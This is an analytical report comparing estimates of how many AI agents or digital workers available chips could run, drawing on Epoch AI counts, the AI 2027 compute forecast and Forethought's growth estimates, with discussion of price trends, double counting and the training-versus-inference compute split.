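To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI had to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. One method uses human thinking speed, which gives 240,000 tokens for an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that one GPT-5 token equals one token of human thought, which Epoch AI doubts is generally true. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, while other tasks take it more.

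The other method uses tests by METR, a research group that gives AI systems software tasks and measures how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

Combining the methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per working day, 11 times the figure from thinking speed. Steinhardt's estimates of thought in full sentences and thought in flashes also differ by a factor of 11.

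The next table shows how the guess about GPT-5's size affects the result. It uses only the compute-based approach, with 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and divides the resulting tokens by each of three values for the number of tokens in a human working day.

| Active parameters | Tokens per day | Workers at 240,000 tokens each | Workers at 800,000 | Workers at 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 100 trillion | 417 million | 125 million | 12.5 million |
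| 120 billion | 42 trillion | 174 million | 52 million | 5.2 million |
| 300 billion | 17 trillion | 69 million | 21 million | 2.1 million |

Model size has a sixfold range, so the top figure in every column is six times the bottom one. Utilization also has a sixfold range, with the same proportional effect. The length of a human working day in tokens is much less certain than either, since 240,000 and 8 million differ by a factor of 33. Including the usage figures reduces the effect of model size on the final estimate, because the number of messages people send does not depend on model size.

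Overtraining, distillation and sparse designs would all affect this calculation by changing the number of active parameters. If OpenAI halved that number, the same chips could generate twice as many tokens. The thinking-speed method would then always give twice as many workers. The METR method would do so only if the smaller model finished each task in the same number of tokens, and the train-to-test results give reason to doubt that it would.

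### The brain-based figure

Older estimates divided a stock of compute by the computing power of a human brain. Epoch AI did the same for comparison, assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. On that assumption, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would support only about 100,000 digital workers.

Epoch AI describes this figure of 100,000 as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times larger. The gap shrinks further if both figures use the same working hours. The brain calculation assumes that each brain runs 24 hours a day. At eight hours each, 10²⁵ FLOP would cover about 350,000 brains, a twentieth of 7 million.

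Most of the rest comes from the compute used per token. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and thinks 8.4 tokens a second uses 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, which is 200 to 1,200 times what Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a worker is a tenth of the brain figure used here, and would give about a million workers running around the clock.

The two approaches measure different things. GPT-5 uses little compute per token, but there are many tasks it cannot do however many tokens it uses, and Epoch AI stresses that 7 million digital workers could not take over the jobs of 7 million people. A brain-based figure is a guess at the compute needed to do everything a person can do. If models have to become much larger to do the remaining tasks, the number of workers the same chips could run would fall towards the brain-based figure.

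Epoch AI notes that, even within those limits, digital workers concentrated on AI research would outnumber the employees of the companies building the strongest models many times over. Those companies have about 10,000 employees between them.

### Counting agents by memory

The October 2026 estimate covers the whole industry. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, two programming assistants. This is close to this report's definition of a copy, except that an agent's speed is not fixed at 10 tokens a second.

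Epoch AI projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, for 2025 through 2027, and worked out how many Nvidia GB300 chips that memory could equip. It then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents that one GB300 can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once for frontier models and about 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

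One reason to start from memory is that chipmakers cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, so projected memory shipments give a ceiling on AI chip production. The other is the kind of work agents do. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, and that the agents were mostly rereading text the models had already processed. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long sessions of this kind now dominate the traffic on commercial AI services.

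Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 assumed that each request was new. Under that assumption, longer inputs make arithmetic the limit at a lower number of users. A rack reaches its maximum output at about 130 simultaneous users with 25,000-token inputs, instead of 870 with shorter ones. Agents avoid most of that arithmetic because the service stores its records of earlier text, so memory is more likely to be the limit.

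In tests of V4-Pro by SemiAnalysis, racks of GB300s produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens as racks of GB200s. The GB300 has 1.5 times as much memory as the GB200 (288 gigabytes against 192) and is rated 1.5 times as fast at four-bit arithmetic, but both read memory at the same speed. The extra memory is a likely reason for the larger gain, because the model's parameters take the same space on both. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters need at least 800 gigabytes in four bits. That leaves at most 736 of the 1,536 gigabytes on eight GB200s for sessions, and at most 1,504 of the 2,304 on eight GB300s, about twice as much.

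Chips with more memory also cost more. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares two similar Nvidia chips, the B200 and the B300, on recorded agent sessions. The B300, with 50 percent more memory, produced more tokens, but the two performed about equally per dollar.

The number of agents a chip can support depends on how quickly it must respond to each one. AgentPerf, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, fixes the speed and the delay before the first token, then measures how many agents a system can sustain. For V4-Pro, it uses speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second per agent. At one fixed level of service, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a chip of the previous generation. That is a 41-fold difference, while the chips' rated arithmetic speeds differ about 7.5-fold (15 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in four bits for the GB300, against 2 × 10¹⁵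 in eight bits for the H200). NVIDIA has an interest in making its newest product look good, but comparing FLOP alone would miss most of a gap that size.

If 57.5 agents per chip is typical, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. Spread across the same chips, 33 to 171 million frontier agents would be one to five per chip.

### What the factor of 11 to 58 measures

The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents on V4-Pro or 33 to 171 million on frontier models, so V4-Pro allows 11 to 58 times as many. The bottom of the frontier range corresponds to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for which Stewart (2026) reports 30 to 60 million agents in *The Epoch Brief*.

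This ratio is useful for questions about hardware, such as how many sessions the world could run if everyone switched to a cheaper open model. It is not an efficiency gain in the sense used for overtraining or quantization, because the models are not equally good. Kimi K2.6, which performs about as well as V4-Pro on tests of agent work, scored 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability in May 2026, close to GPT-5's score from August 2025 and 8 points behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The 1.9 billion agents would so be considerably less capable than the 33 to 171 million, and on hard problems longer answers and repeated tries would use up some of their advantage in numbers.

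Speed also affects the ratio. In spot checks, Epoch AI found that Moonshot AI served Kimi K2.6 at around 35 tokens a second, Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45, and Google served Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. If one count were of agents running at 20 tokens a second and the other of agents running at 45, the slower agents would each write less than half as much, and the ratio would overstate the difference in total output by more than a factor of two.

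Context length can affect the number of copies as much as the choice of model does. By Epoch AI's estimates of token supply, the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could run 2 billion copies of Kimi K2.6 at 10 tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 600 million with inputs of 25,000, and 50 million with inputs of 128,000. V4-Pro compresses its records of earlier text, so it needs unusually little hardware to run at long contexts. The companies that make closed models have not published comparable details.

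Prices are a further problem because they include profit. Epoch AI lists "agent-hour costs" among its inputs along with serving benchmarks. Outsiders cannot benchmark a closed model on their own chips, so they mostly have to infer its running cost from its price. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50 percent on its models and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi's, so on those guesses GPT-5.5 costs only about 3.75 times as much to run. If the frontier counts rest on prices with a similar margin, the factor of 11 to 58 would correspond to a factor of about 5 to 29 in running cost.

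### From agents to workers

Li and Bye compare agents with employees by hours worked. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week. The frontier agents would then work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, and the V4-Pro agents would work as many hours as 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The October 2025 method would give a different answer because it counts tokens. At 20 tokens a second, the slowest level in AgentPerf for V4-Pro, an agent writes 1.7 million tokens a day. That equals seven human working days by the thinking-speed method, but only about two thirds of one at the 2.7 million tokens per day used for Epoch AI's median. At the 2.7 million rate, 1.9 billion agents would do the work of roughly 1.2 billion people instead of 8 billion. Li and Bye note that agents can work much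 faster than people and that the quality of their work varies, so an estimate based on hours can be too high or too low.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | OpenAI's inference chips, about 480,000 H100 equivalents | All chips that memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 could equip |
| Limit on the count | Arithmetic, at 5 to 30 percent of peak speed | Memory supply and measured agents per chip |
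| Unit | A person's daily work, in tokens | One session that never stops |
| Result | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) | 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, about 1.9 billion on V4-Pro |

### Too few chips or too many

The agent count is the number the hardware could run, and Li and Bye give two reasons why fewer may run. Data centres take time to build, so chips with memory shipped in 2027 may not come into use until later. Demand may also grow too slowly. At current growth of about fivefold a year, the leading developers' annual revenue would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027, whereas using only 20 percent of the hardware to serve paying customers at today's API prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year.

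That revenue range spans a factor of two, as does the range for Claude Fable 5. If the low and high ends of the two ranges correspond, a fifth of 30 to 60 million agents would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion, or about $50 an hour for each agent. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a software engineer is paid $50 to $100 an hour. For customers to pay that much for agents, millions of them at once would each have to do about as much useful work in an hour as an engineer does, so Li and Bye's worry about a glut is easy to understand.

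Five months earlier, Epoch AI had warned of a shortage. It estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at the companies that use it most. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. Meta's employees used around 1 million output tokens a day each, and an Apple engineer with a reported allowance of $300 a day could buy up to 25 million from Kimi K2.6. These figures imply demand of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

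Epoch AI found that total token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The next table shows when, at those rates, demand would overtake the supply from GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

| Input per request | Supply, output tokens per second | Overtaken at the high estimate of demand | Overtaken at the low estimate |
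|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | After 18 months | After about 4 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | After 5 months | After about 3 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | Already | After 10 months |

The low and high estimates of demand differ 20-fold, so the dates of shortages are very uncertain. But shortages should come first for long contexts, which agents use.

The shortage forecast measures demand in tokens, while the glut forecast measures it in dollars at today's prices. If developers keep cutting prices, customers could use all the new capacity while paying far less than $2.6 trillion, and the chips' owners might not recover what they spent. Epoch AI also expects that in a shortage, everyday users would move to smaller models and leave the largest ones for work that justifies the price. The actual number of agents would then fall between the frontier count and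 the V4-Pro count.

### Capacity growing faster than compute

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, a measure designed for this kind of estimate. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) describes the index, which compares chips by memory and by communication between chips as well as by FLOP. Nine days later, Li combined the index with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold while its eight-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

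Sales of more and faster chips explain the factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of 1.8 (4.6 divided by 2.6) is extra agent work for each unit of rated arithmetic. The two totals do not show how much of it comes from better hardware or software. Hardware probably accounts for much of it, because the index is meant to capture differences between chips that FLOP ratings miss, and the step from GB200 to GB300 shows how large those differences can be. Software can also produce gains of similar size on unchanged chips. The vLLM project sped up DeepSeek's models by a factor of 1.5, mainly through software.

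The 4.6-fold growth is faster than the 3.4-fold growth Epoch AI projected in May, but well short of the tenfold growth it reported in token use. Scaling a count of agents in line with FLOP would have given a figure 43 percent too low after one year. If the gap persisted for three years, the figure would be too low by a factor of more than five.

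## AI 2027 and Forethought: efficiency gains in forecasts of rapid AI progress

Epoch AI's counts describe chips and models at one point in time. People who forecast rapid AI progress also have to assume how quickly models will become more efficient to run. They expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, and the speed of that research depends partly on how many copies can work on it. Two forecasts from early 2025 make this assumption in a form outsiders can check.

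### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an American company that automates its own research during 2027 and has a superintelligent AI by the end of the year. In the summary of *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimated that the company could use 6 percent of its compute to run about 1 million copies of that AI at 50 times human thinking speed.

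Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, and the leading company to use 15 to 20 percent of them. That company would average 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. Dean assigns 6 percent of those to running AI researchers, or about 900,000, which he rounds to 1 million. He keeps the share low because running more AI researchers would leave fewer chips for their experiments, which get 35 percent. The hardware forecast looks good so far. Dean expected the leading company to average 1 million H100 equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI imply about 0.9 million.

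Dean then assumes that the company designs its own inference chip, with help from its AI. One such chip does the arithmetic of 100 H100s, reads memory as fast as 200 of them, and holds 17.8 terabytes. About 10,000 of these chips make up the 6 percent. H100s would give the company half the memory speed for the same arithmetic, and so roughly half the output.

To size the scenario's 2026 model, Dean starts from an estimate that GPT-4o has 200 billion active parameters. The 2026 model takes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, about 1,000 times as much as GPT-4, so he multiplies by the square root of 1,000. That gives 6.3 trillion parameters, and he uses 10 trillion. The Chinchilla rule gives about 13 trillion for a dense model trained with the same compute, so his starting point includes no overtraining. He expects distillation and other algorithmic progress to shrink the company's best model to 2 trillion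 parameters by the end of 2027, while its ability rises from that of a median human researcher to far above any person's.

Dean counts parameters as "dense-equivalent", meaning the size of a dense model that would cost as much to run. In his example, a sparse model with 2.5 trillion active parameters out of 20 trillion counts as 10 trillion. This is four times its active parameters, which makes sparse models more expensive to run than the 2N formula does. He does not apply this adjustment to GPT-4o, whose active parameters he scales up directly.

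The company can choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. Dean works through the choice for 1,000 chips and a 10-trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter. The model takes up 5 terabytes of a chip's memory, which leaves 11 terabytes for sessions after a reserve. With 20,000 tokens of context, each session takes 25 gigabytes, so 440 fit. To write one token for each session, the chip has to read all 16 terabytes, which it can do 45 times a second. The 1,000 chips therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If the company instead spreads each installation of the model over ten chips and runs only ten sessions per installation, it gets 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, but only a fifteenth of the total output.

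Dean picks a point between these extremes for each quarter of 2027. His detailed figures for the last quarter are lower than the ones in his summary:

| | Summary | Detailed table, last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 million | 600,000 |
| Speed of each copy | 500 words (about 670 tokens) a second | 430 tokens a second |
| Total output | 670 million tokens a second | 258 million tokens a second |
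| Equivalent copies at 10 tokens a second | 67 million | 26 million |
| Share of the chips' rated four-bit speed, for a dense model | 67% | 26% |

The last two rows are calculated from Dean's inputs, assuming that a chip's speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. The detailed figure falls within the 5 to 30 percent of peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for real services. The lower count is safer to quote because the summary's figure is far outside that range, though a sparse model would need less arithmetic than a dense one.

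Smaller models add less to the detailed count than one might expect. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the number of chips used for this work grows 2.5-fold and the model shrinks to a fifth of its size, but total output grows only 3.7-fold, or 1.5-fold per chip. Each copy runs nearly twice as fast by the end, and faster copies use the hardware less efficiently.

Dean's count of 600,000 copies is consistent with the hardware-based estimate. His million H100 equivalents are 1 percent of the world's stock, and 1 percent of Li and Bye's 33 to 171 million frontier agents is 330,000 to 1.7 million. But Dean's copies write about ten times as fast as the commercial services that Epoch AI checked. At Epoch AI's median of 2.7 million tokens for a human working day, the 600,000 copies would do the daily work of about 8 million people.

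### Twenty-five times as many AI researchers a year

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, estimate a growth rate instead of a population of AI copies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. They reason that human research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year, while AI research effort grows so fast that it would dominate soon after the two became equal.

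Forethought's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that AI models of a given ability become about 10 times more efficient to run each year, while the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying these gives 25 times as many instances of equal ability each year. Including a further threefold yearly gain from post-training, which rests on an informal estimate by Anthropic, would raise the figure to 75.

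One of the two supports for the tenfold figure is a comparison of prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a version of GPT-3.5 with 175 billion parameters, which scored 64.8 percent on MMLU. By early 2025, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 73.0 percent, cost about $0.04 per million tokens to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this 500-fold fall as around tenfold a year, but it took only about two and a quarter years, so the rate was closer to 16-fold a year.

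The other support is theoretical and weaker. Forethought estimates that "effective" training compute grows more than tenfold a year, 4.5-fold from larger training runs and threefold from better algorithms. It then assumes that each doubling halves the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability. A footnote gives a less favourable rule, based on the square-root relationship in Chinchilla scaling: doubling running efficiency takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency. By that rule, a tenfold gain in effective training compute raises running efficiency only about 3.2-fold, and the number of instances grows eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

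The same footnote cites research on a simple board game in which using ten times the training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of 15, so the tenfold figure isn't unreasonable, though the evidence for it comes mainly from prices.

### Epoch AI's price of thought

Epoch AI published a much larger study of prices, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), in September 2026. Roodman measured the lowest cost, at each date since 2023, of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

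The study measures the price of a whole answer rather than a single token, so longer answers can offset a low price per token. An earlier Epoch AI analysis compared prices per million tokens and found that they fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that OpenAI's o3 series reached 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. Costs fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold).

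MacAskill and Moorhouse's input of 10 is therefore a little below the measured average. But the rate depends heavily on how long ago a model first reached the score. Costs fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Over a further two years, 4.7-fold a year makes a task 22 times cheaper, while a constant 13-fold would make it 169 times cheaper. The fast early rate looks like the relevant one for the first automated researchers, because only the newest models would have their abilities. But Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium when they reach a new level, until competition removes it. Some of the early fall would then come from lower profits, which would not let the same chips run more copies.

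### Why prices are an imperfect measure of compute

A token's price depends on the cost of the chips and the seller's profit, as well as the chip time needed to produce the token. The comparison with GPT-3.5 shows how much chip costs and profit can matter. OpenAI was the only seller of its model, while many companies can run Llama and have to compete on price.

The 500-fold fall divides roughly into three parts. Llama 3.1 8B has 1/22 as many parameters as GPT-3.5, so it does 1/22 as much arithmetic per token. Chips improved by about 1.35 times a year in computation per dollar, according to a figure MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, or about a factor of two over the period. That leaves a factor of about 12 for shorter number formats, fuller use of the chips, better software and lower profit margins.

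Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by its lowest available token price, then estimated how fast the cost fell at a constant score. Among models with the best combinations of price and performance, it fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then used only open models, which anyone can run, so their price should stay near cost, and divided out the fall in chip prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

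Their results also vary with model ability. Costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Across all models, including those that cheaper or better models had already beaten, costs fell about half as fast.

Prices across the whole market have fallen much less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated the ability of 782 models from their benchmark scores and measured how list prices changed for a given ability. These prices fell about 40 percent (1.7-fold) a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months. Existing models' prices barely changed, and nearly all the gain came from new models that offered more ability for about the same price.

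This doesn't refute Epoch AI's figure, because Zhu tracks the average price across models of all abilities, while Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach one score. A company that runs copies for its own research would choose its most efficient model, so Roodman's approach is closer to what a forecaster needs. Zhu also tried to measure the price per finished task and found no clear decline, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, and the token counts came from a single date.

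List prices exclude discounts for stored input, bulk orders and large customers, so actual prices may have fallen faster than Zhu found. They are also a poor guide to the cost of a particular task. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80 percent below GPT-5.4's but cost 38 percent more to use across the tasks tested. The number of thinking tokens varied up to 9.7-fold between runs of the same question.

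Benchmarks can also mislead. Zhu could check nine of the older benchmarks for signs that questions had leaked into training text, and found such signs in six. A small model that has seen the questions can match a larger model's score at a lower price without being as able. Leaving out the suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but with some statistical methods it cut the estimated fall in prices by more than half. If benchmarks overstate the ability of cheap models, forecasters will also overstate the number of useful copies.

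### Counting the same savings twice

Overtraining, distillation, quantization and sparse designs all make it cheaper to reach a given score, so the trends above already include their gains. Gundlach and colleagues note that their threefold "algorithmic" gain could include distillation, better training data and mixtures of experts. A forecaster who multiplies a price trend by a gain from any of these practices counts that gain twice.

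Multiplying Forethought's tenfold yearly gain by 8.75, the saving from overtraining in the comparison of Llama 3 8B with Chinchilla, would count the small size of one model twice. The tenfold figure already comes from the price of Llama 3.1 8B. Extra multipliers would also double-count gains in Dean's estimate. His memory calculation assumes four-bit numbers, his parameter counts allow for sparse designs, and his reduction from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion accounts for distillation.

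Hardware can enter a forecast twice in the same way. Prices fall partly because each dollar buys more computation, and growth in the stock of chips measured in FLOP reflects the same improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply a price trend by such a hardware trend. Dividing their tenfold gain by 1.35 to remove cheaper chips reduces the growth in instances from 25-fold to about 19-fold a year. The table multiplies several efficiency estimates by their 2.5-fold hardware growth:

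| Efficiency estimate | Gain per year | Growth in instances per year | What else the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, price comparison | 10 | 25 | Cheaper chips, lower margins |
| Roodman, average of five benchmarks | 13 | 33 | Cheaper chips, lower margins |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is first reached | 4.7 | 12 | Cheaper chips, probably less change in margins |
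| MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote | 3.2 | 8 | Nothing, but it is a theoretical rule |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3 | 7.5 | Little, if their adjustments are right |

Over three years, 25-fold annual growth multiplies the number of instances by about 15,600, and 7.5-fold annual growth multiplies it by about 420. The lower rate seems better to combine with growth in FLOP, because it comes closest to measuring the computation per task. Combining it with Li's estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year could count some gains twice, because that estimate includes improvements in memory as well as arithmetic, and the threefold figure may still include some of these.

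Another problem with the 75-fold estimate is that, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, many post-training improvements work by making better use of extra inference compute, so each copy finishes fewer tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers used larger models and longer answers.

### Training compute that a forecast has already spent

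Overtraining reduces the compute needed to run a model only by increasing the compute used to train it. A forecaster who assumes this saving therefore also has to account for the extra training compute.

The company in Dean's forecast would not have enough compute to shrink its model this way. Epoch AI quotes estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson that training a smaller model on more text can cut the compute needed to run it by a factor of about five, but takes 16 times the training compute. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, that would be 3.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Dean gives the company about 1.15 × 10²⁹ FLOP for all purposes in 2027, including experiments and paying customers, and assumes that it starts no large pre-training runs that year.

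Distillation fits the compute budget much better. Dean sets aside 22 percent of the last quarter's compute for generating training data, which is enough for the 10-trillion-parameter model to process about 440 trillion tokens, 29 times the text that Meta used for Llama 3 8B. It is unclear whether a student a fifth of the size could keep its teacher's abilities. Epoch AI's guess that distillation gives a several-fold saving makes this plausible, but Dean also needs the smaller model to be far more capable than the original.

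MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of 25-fold yearly growth in the number of AI researchers assumes that developers turn all progress in training into models that take less compute to run. They say that developers could use this progress for fewer and smarter models instead. The growth in numbers and the growth in ability are alternative uses of the same training compute, so a forecast of 25 times as many AI researchers each year that also expects each one to get smarter at today's pace counts that compute twice.

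Some algorithmic improvements also depend on larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a sparse design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The experiments by Ludziejewski and colleagues showed the same pattern. If part of the yearly gain in efficiency appears only because training runs keep growing, that part would stop when the runs stopped growing. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development without more hardware should then expect a somewhat smaller speed-up. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

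### The case for increasing returns

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* that the number of AI copies a developer can run grows more than proportionally with its compute. A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the same model. It can also use twice as much compute for training, which lets it make a model of the same quality that needs less compute to run, so the chips can run even more copies.

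Suppose that increasing training compute by a factor of 10^β makes running a model of fixed quality cheaper by a factor of 10^α. If the developer keeps the same split between training and running as its total compute C grows, then

number of copies ∝ C × C^(α/β)

The first C is the extra hardware, and the second factor is the reduction in compute needed to run each copy. If ten times as much training compute cuts running compute tenfold, α and β are equal and doubling the compute budget gives four times as many copies. With the Villalobos and Atkinson figures for overtraining, α = 0.7 and β = 1.2, doubling the budget gives three times as many copies and a tenfold budget gives 38 times as many. When extra training compute can no longer reduce running compute, the second factor disappears and the number of copies grows only in proportion to the hardware.

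The developer does the extra training, so this effect is not double counting. But it holds only as long as the exchange rate does, and by the Chinchilla loss formula that rate worsens steeply as a model shrinks. Near a fourteenth of Chinchilla's size, for example, a tenfold increase in the training budget would give only about 14 times as many copies.

Much of the progress since 2022 also came from correcting an early mistake, which developers can do only once. GPT-3 was much too large for its training text. By the same formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 4.4 trillion tokens would match it with two thirds of the training compute, and would take 22 times less compute to run. Developers can't make the same double saving with Llama 3 8B, because a smaller model would need more training compute to match it. Even with unlimited text, the formula implies that a matching model would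 need at least about 2.9 billion parameters, so overtraining alone could reduce the compute needed to run it by a factor of at most 2.7. Any further savings have to come from distillation, better data, new designs or hardware.

Those sources of efficiency could still yield large gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood. Dean guesses that the brain is equivalent to a dense model of about 1 trillion parameters and that a well-designed AI could be smaller. Both comparisons rest on rough guesses about the brain. The first is also about learning, and an algorithm that needs less computation to learn does not necessarily produce a model that needs little computation to run.

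### Erdil's argument for parity

Erdil argued in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that developers should use comparable amounts of compute for training and inference, although increasing returns might suggest putting most of a growing budget into training. He gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If using ten times as much compute on training lets it use a tenth as much on inference with no loss of quality, it should use 10 units on each, which cuts its total from 101 to 20. Repeating the trade would bring the total back to 101, with 100 units going to training.

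In the notation above, the cheapest split gives training a share of

α ÷ (α + β)

of the total. Equal exchange rates give half. The overtraining figures of 0.7 and 1.2 give 37 percent. For tasks where the model tries many times and software can check the answers cheaply, Epoch AI's table lists a trade of 3 for 6, which gives 67 percent. To justify a tenfold difference between training and inference, the exchange rate would have to be about ten to one, and Erdil found no evidence for anything so lopsided.

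Erdil's argument is compatible with increasing returns, since a developer that keeps the best split between training and inference as it grows still gets them. But it limits how much a forecaster can add for overtraining as a separate step. A developer that trains a model once on a small budget and then serves it to a billion people can save a great deal by training longer. Once training and inference costs are close, moving more chips into training raises the total cost.

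Dean forecasts similar shares of compute for training and running models, although he doesn't cite parity as a reason. In 2024, the leading company in his forecast uses 40 percent of its compute for training and 36 percent for serving users, research automation and monitoring. In the last quarter of 2027, the shares are 20 and 23 percent, and most of the rest goes to experiments and synthetic data.

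In the current trends that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and inference compute only 2.5-fold. If the two started equal, training would take 85 percent of the combined total after three years. Their scenarios for the next decade instead assume that both grow 2.5-fold a year, which keeps the split constant.

Erdil names several things that could upset the parity between training and inference compute. Developers can't predict demand accurately, memory limits inference more than training, and compute bought later is cheaper. The most important is that the trades between training and inference compute could "run out of steam". If extra training could no longer make models more efficient to run and demand kept growing, inference would take a rising share of compute.

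### Data that would settle the disagreement

Prices can't show whether efficiency gains are slowing, but running successive models on the same chips and tasks, and measuring the chip time per correct answer, could. Anyone can do this for open models, and using new questions would keep leaked answers from inflating the newer models' scores. If the chip time needed for a given ability were still falling tenfold a year two or three years after a model first reached it, MacAskill and Moorhouse's input would look right. If it were falling only threefold a year, their figure of 25 would drop to about 8.

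It is harder for outsiders to observe how much extra training compute it takes to reduce the compute needed to run a model. Developers would need to publish how much compute went into each small model, including its share of the compute used to train the teacher model and generate the teacher's text. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on the extra training compute for each further halving of running compute staying roughly constant. The Chinchilla formula predicts that it will rise steeply, but the formula is based on small models and leaves out distillation.

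Tracking how a company splits its compute between training and inference over several years would test whether extra training compute can still reduce the compute needed for inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44 percent of its chips to serve users in 2025. That is consistent with an equal split but can't confirm it, because the remaining chips were used for experiments as well as training. If the share used for serving rose steeply at a company whose models were already heavily overtrained, that would be good evidence that more training could do little to reduce inference compute further.

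Davidson also wants AI companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress. Testing the same improvement in small and large training runs would show how much of the yearly gain depends on scale, and so how much would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.
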